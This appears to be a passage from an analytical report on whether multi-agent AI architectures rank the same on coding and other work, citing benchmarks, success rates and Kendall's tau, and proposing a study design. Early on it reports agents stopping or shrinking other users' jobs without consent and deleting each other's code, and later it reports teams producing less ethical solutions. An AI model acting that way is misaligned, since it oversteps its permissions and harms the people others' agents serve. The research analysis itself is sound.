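| Developers share test machines before a release | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | Telling every agent the order of priority |
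| Patients share a full clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen on time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | Stricter booking instructions |
| Friends share a food order or a booking | One user's specific request honoured | About twice the team's rate | | Blocking checkout while messages are unread |

Software scored every outcome from the logs, so teams did worse under strict checks outside code too. Some of the behaviour also resembled that of coding agents. When friends placed a shared order, somebody nearly always sent the special request to the agent that completed the order, but that agent had the message in its context in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases. Similarly, about a third of the messages between coding agents in ParallACT went unread. GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other researchers' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, much as coding agents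 had deleted each other's lines of code.

The remedies carried over less well. A lead agent helped researchers share their budget, and groups of four or eight with a lead outperformed the coordinator. Letting only a lead check out a group order made almost no difference. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with Opus 5, 47 per cent succeeded under this rule and 46 per cent succeeded with no change. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73 per cent.

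Whether messages helped depended on the setting. With Opus 5, teams sharing the computing budget achieved 30 per cent of the best possible value with messages and 7 per cent without. In the clinic, teams without messages did better, at 81 per cent compared with 70. Paliskara and colleagues note that the clinic's agents also had shared patient notes, which let them pass on information without sending messages.

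The coordinator's lead was not fixed either. Stricter instructions raised Opus 5's clinic teams to 95 per cent, although the coordinator did not receive them. The experiments also differ from most coding benchmarks because the agents served users with competing wishes. Part of a team's loss may come from each agent favouring its own user, which a team with one shared goal would avoid.

### A game in which teams do better

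*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested longer jobs in an online role-playing game. Its 100 hand-written tasks involve 3 to 20 agents with different skills and starting places. In one task, miners collect ore and coal, a smelter makes iron bars, and smiths forge the bars into weapons. The agents have 25 to 55 rounds, depending on the task. In each round, every agent reads a description of its surroundings and takes one action, such as sending a chat message. A script then checks the result, for example by counting the items the agents hold.

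Gemini 3 Flash completed 52.0 per cent of the tasks, the most of the four main models. The others were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and DeepSeek R1-70B. Current leading models would probably do better than these four.

Shu and colleagues also measured how much of the agents' effort was useful. They worked backwards from the action that achieved the goal, asking a model which earlier actions made it possible. The score is the share of all actions that contributed. In a task where a lumberjack supplied logs to a woodworker and a wizard, 12 of 27 actions contributed, a score of 0.44.

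Gemini's average was 0.320, which the researchers interpret to mean that less than a third of its actions contributed to success. However, every failed task scores zero, even if the agents did most of the work correctly, so the average reflects failed tasks as well as wasted actions. On the tasks that Gemini completed, the average was 0.609, so about three-fifths of its actions were useful.

State drift occurred here as well. Stale or redundant messages made up 38 per cent of the communication errors the researchers found for Gemini. In one case, an agent asked the wizard about sticks for a staff the wizard had already made.

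Unlike in CooperBench, the team did better than a single agent. The team completed 52.0 per cent of the game tasks, while one agent with every role and item completed 28.6 per cent. A team without messages completed 22.9 per cent, so messages were far more useful than in CooperBench. The two lower rates probably come from a smaller set of 35 tasks, but the team scored 54.3 per cent on a set of that size, so this doesn't explain the difference.

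The game's rules may explain much of the team's advantage. A team of ten can take ten actions in a round, while a single agent presumably gets one, so the single agent may run out of time. A coding agent working alone doesn't have this handicap unless the benchmark sets a tight deadline.

### Five architectures on six kinds of work

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) makes a more direct comparison. The later version of the study tests five architectures on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The architectures are a single agent, independent agents whose answers the system joins without comparing them, a lead agent with workers, peers who debate, and a hybrid in which a lead's workers can also message each other. Every architecture has the same tools and the same limit on total steps.

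The table shows average success rates in per cent for five of the benchmarks.

| Work | One agent | Independent agents | Lead with workers | Peers | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | about 55 | 63.1 | 60.9 | 60.4 |
| Office tasks, such as email and calendars | 62.9 | about 56 | 62.1 | 66.4 | 62.1 |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8 | 17.0 | 28.2 | 33.2 | 34.6 |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2 | 44.4 | 50.6 | 49.4 | 51.1 |
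| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 | 32.2 | 29.4 |

On the sixth benchmark, web research, agents working as peers raised the success rate from 31.8 to 34.7 per cent. A lead agent with workers made almost no difference, and independent agents did about a third worse than one agent.

Someone choosing an architecture based on the software results would pick a single agent. A single agent was also best for crafting, but it was by far the worst for financial analysis, where a lead agent with workers succeeded nearly twice as often.

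### Why the best architecture changes

Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast between finance and crafting mainly to how well the work can be divided among agents. To analyse a merger, one agent can study news and regulation, another the company's filings, and a third the effect on operations. A lead agent can then combine their findings. A single agent has to do these searches one after another and may run out of steps before finishing.

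Crafting a stone wall in Minecraft takes three steps in a fixed order: look up the recipe, place six blocks and craft the wall. In the researchers' example, the team of agents assigned the recipe lookup to one agent and an inventory check to another, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the other two used part of the shared budget.

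Some of the shop's jobs divide naturally into parts, such as a report on five countries. Others have to be done in sequence. To issue a refund, an agent has to find the order, then check the payment, then return the money.

This explanation is plausible, but Kim and colleagues reached it by examining runs whose results they already knew. A stronger test would be to rate new jobs by how separable they are and then predict, before running them, which architecture will perform best.

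Their evidence about tools is weaker. They argue that dividing the work hurts performance more on tasks with many tools, because each agent has a smaller budget for learning and using them. The association looked strong at first (*p* = 0.002) but was no longer significant once they allowed for having only six benchmarks (*p* = 0.205). The averages don't fit the explanation very well either. Peers beat a single agent on the office tasks, which had 16 tools, while a lead with workers did poorly on the command-line tasks, which had two.

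### How well the rankings agree

Kendall's τ measures how far two rankings agree. For every pair of architectures, one checks whether both rankings put the same one ahead. If *C* pairs agree and *D* disagree, and there are no ties,

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*).

Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are opposite. Five architectures make ten pairs. The software and crafting rankings order nine of these pairs the same way and one differently, so τ is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. The software and financial analysis rankings agree on four pairs and disagree on six, so τ is −0.2. For software and office tasks, τ is about 0.3.

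Kim and colleagues report that the rankings were stable across domains (τ = 0.89), which is hard to reconcile with their own averages.

The averages don't prove the opposite either. Software fixing and command-line tasks are both technical work, yet their architecture rankings also have a τ of −0.2. The most likely reason is chance, since each model attempted only 20 tasks on each of these benchmarks, and the top four architectures for software are within 3 points of each other. With five architectures, two unrelated rankings would reach a τ of 0.8 or more about 4 per cent of the time, so even the match between software and crafting could be luck. The large differences in finance and crafting are much more reliable than the order of architectures on software.

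### A rule that did not transfer

Kim and colleagues also derived a rule that needs no ranking: adding agents tends to help if a single agent succeeds less than about 45 per cent of the time, and to hurt if it succeeds more often. Their full statistical model correctly predicted the best architecture in 87 per cent of held-out cases, but those cases came from the same six benchmarks. When they applied it to three newer models on web research, it predicted that the hybrid architecture would do best for all three, but a different architecture did better each time.

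*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* tested the 45 per cent rule on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. A team with a planner, a database agent and a policy adviser did worse than a single agent in 12 of 13 valid combinations of model and domain. In two of those 12, the single agent scored clearly below 45 per cent, so the rule predicted that a team would do better, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower.

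The team had a serious handicap because its planner couldn't see the definitions of the database agent's tools. Only a quarter of the planner's orders to change data went through exactly as written. A better-designed team might have done better, so the result is evidence against applying the rule automatically, but it doesn't show that teams are bad at customer service.

### What code provides besides a test

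Git and tests check the work and also help agents coordinate. Because code is divided into files, agents can work without interfering with each other, as most did in Anthropic's game-building swarms.

An architecture may therefore rank well on code tasks because it relies on these tools. Independent workers can manage with few messages if a test catches their mistakes after each merge. If the same workers write a market report, nothing automatically compares one agent's sales forecast with another's staffing plan, so a lead who reads every section could help more. Other work can have similar aids, such as the clinic's shared notes, but a team usually has to set them up.

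Training also differs between code and other work, because it is harder to reward a model for success that is vague or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The article also reports that when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

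Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents produced. DELEGATE-52 found a related gap in document editing, where most models preserved Python code almost perfectly but damaged other documents.

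Architectures could rank the same on code and open-ended work even if they all do worse on open-ended work, as long as their performance drops by the same amount. The ranking could change if an architecture depends on a skill that models have mainly for code. For example, a reviewing agent helps a team more when it can run the work than when it has to judge an argument. If experts reject every architecture's research paper, there is no ranking to compare with the one from code.

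The checks can also miss things that matter to the user. Anthropic compared single agents with teams in a simulated consultancy and a simulated software team, and found that the teams' solutions were more effective but less ethical. A benchmark that measures only whether the product works would score the teams higher and miss the ethical difference.

### A study that would test the premise

To test premise 6 directly, researchers would rank the same architectures on code and on several other kinds of work, then compare the rankings. The study would need the following steps:

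1. Choose about eight architectures, and use the same models and budgets for each.
2. Choose work such as programming, financial analysis, scheduling and document editing. Each kind should include some jobs that divide easily and some whose steps have a fixed order.
3. Select jobs that a single agent completes about half the time, so that every architecture has room to do better or worse.
4. Plant known faults in correct deliverables, such as an outdated price or a missing section, and adjust the checks until they catch about the same share in every kind of work.
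5. Run every architecture several times on a few hundred jobs of each kind.
6. Calculate τ between the code ranking and each of the others.

The second step matters because a difference between code and finance results might come from how easily the jobs divide. If rankings depended mainly on how a job divides, code results could help in choosing a team for other jobs with the same structure. The shop could then use results from easily divided programming jobs to choose a team for its report on five countries, but not for its refunds.

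The fourth step prevents unequal checks from creating a false difference between results on code and results on reports. If software tests caught 90 per cent of planted faults and a reader of reports caught 30 per cent, an error-prone architecture would look much better on reports than on code.

The researchers would also have to measure how reliable the code ranking is. They could split the code tasks at random into two halves, rank the architectures on each, and compare the rankings. A τ of 0.4 between code and finance would be strong evidence that the ranking transfers poorly if the two halves agreed at a τ of 0.9, but it would be no evidence against the premise if they agreed at only 0.4.

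Kim and colleagues came closest to this design, but their study doesn't settle the question. Single agents did much worse on some of their benchmarks than on others, and the researchers didn't test whether the checks were equally strict. The type of work also varied with the structure of the jobs, since the separable jobs came from finance and the sequential ones from Minecraft. Paliskara and colleagues used strict checks in all four settings, but they had only three scenarios about software and too few architectures for a useful rank correlation.

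Kim and colleagues have published the result of every task they ran, so other researchers could estimate how reliable each of their rankings is without running new experiments.
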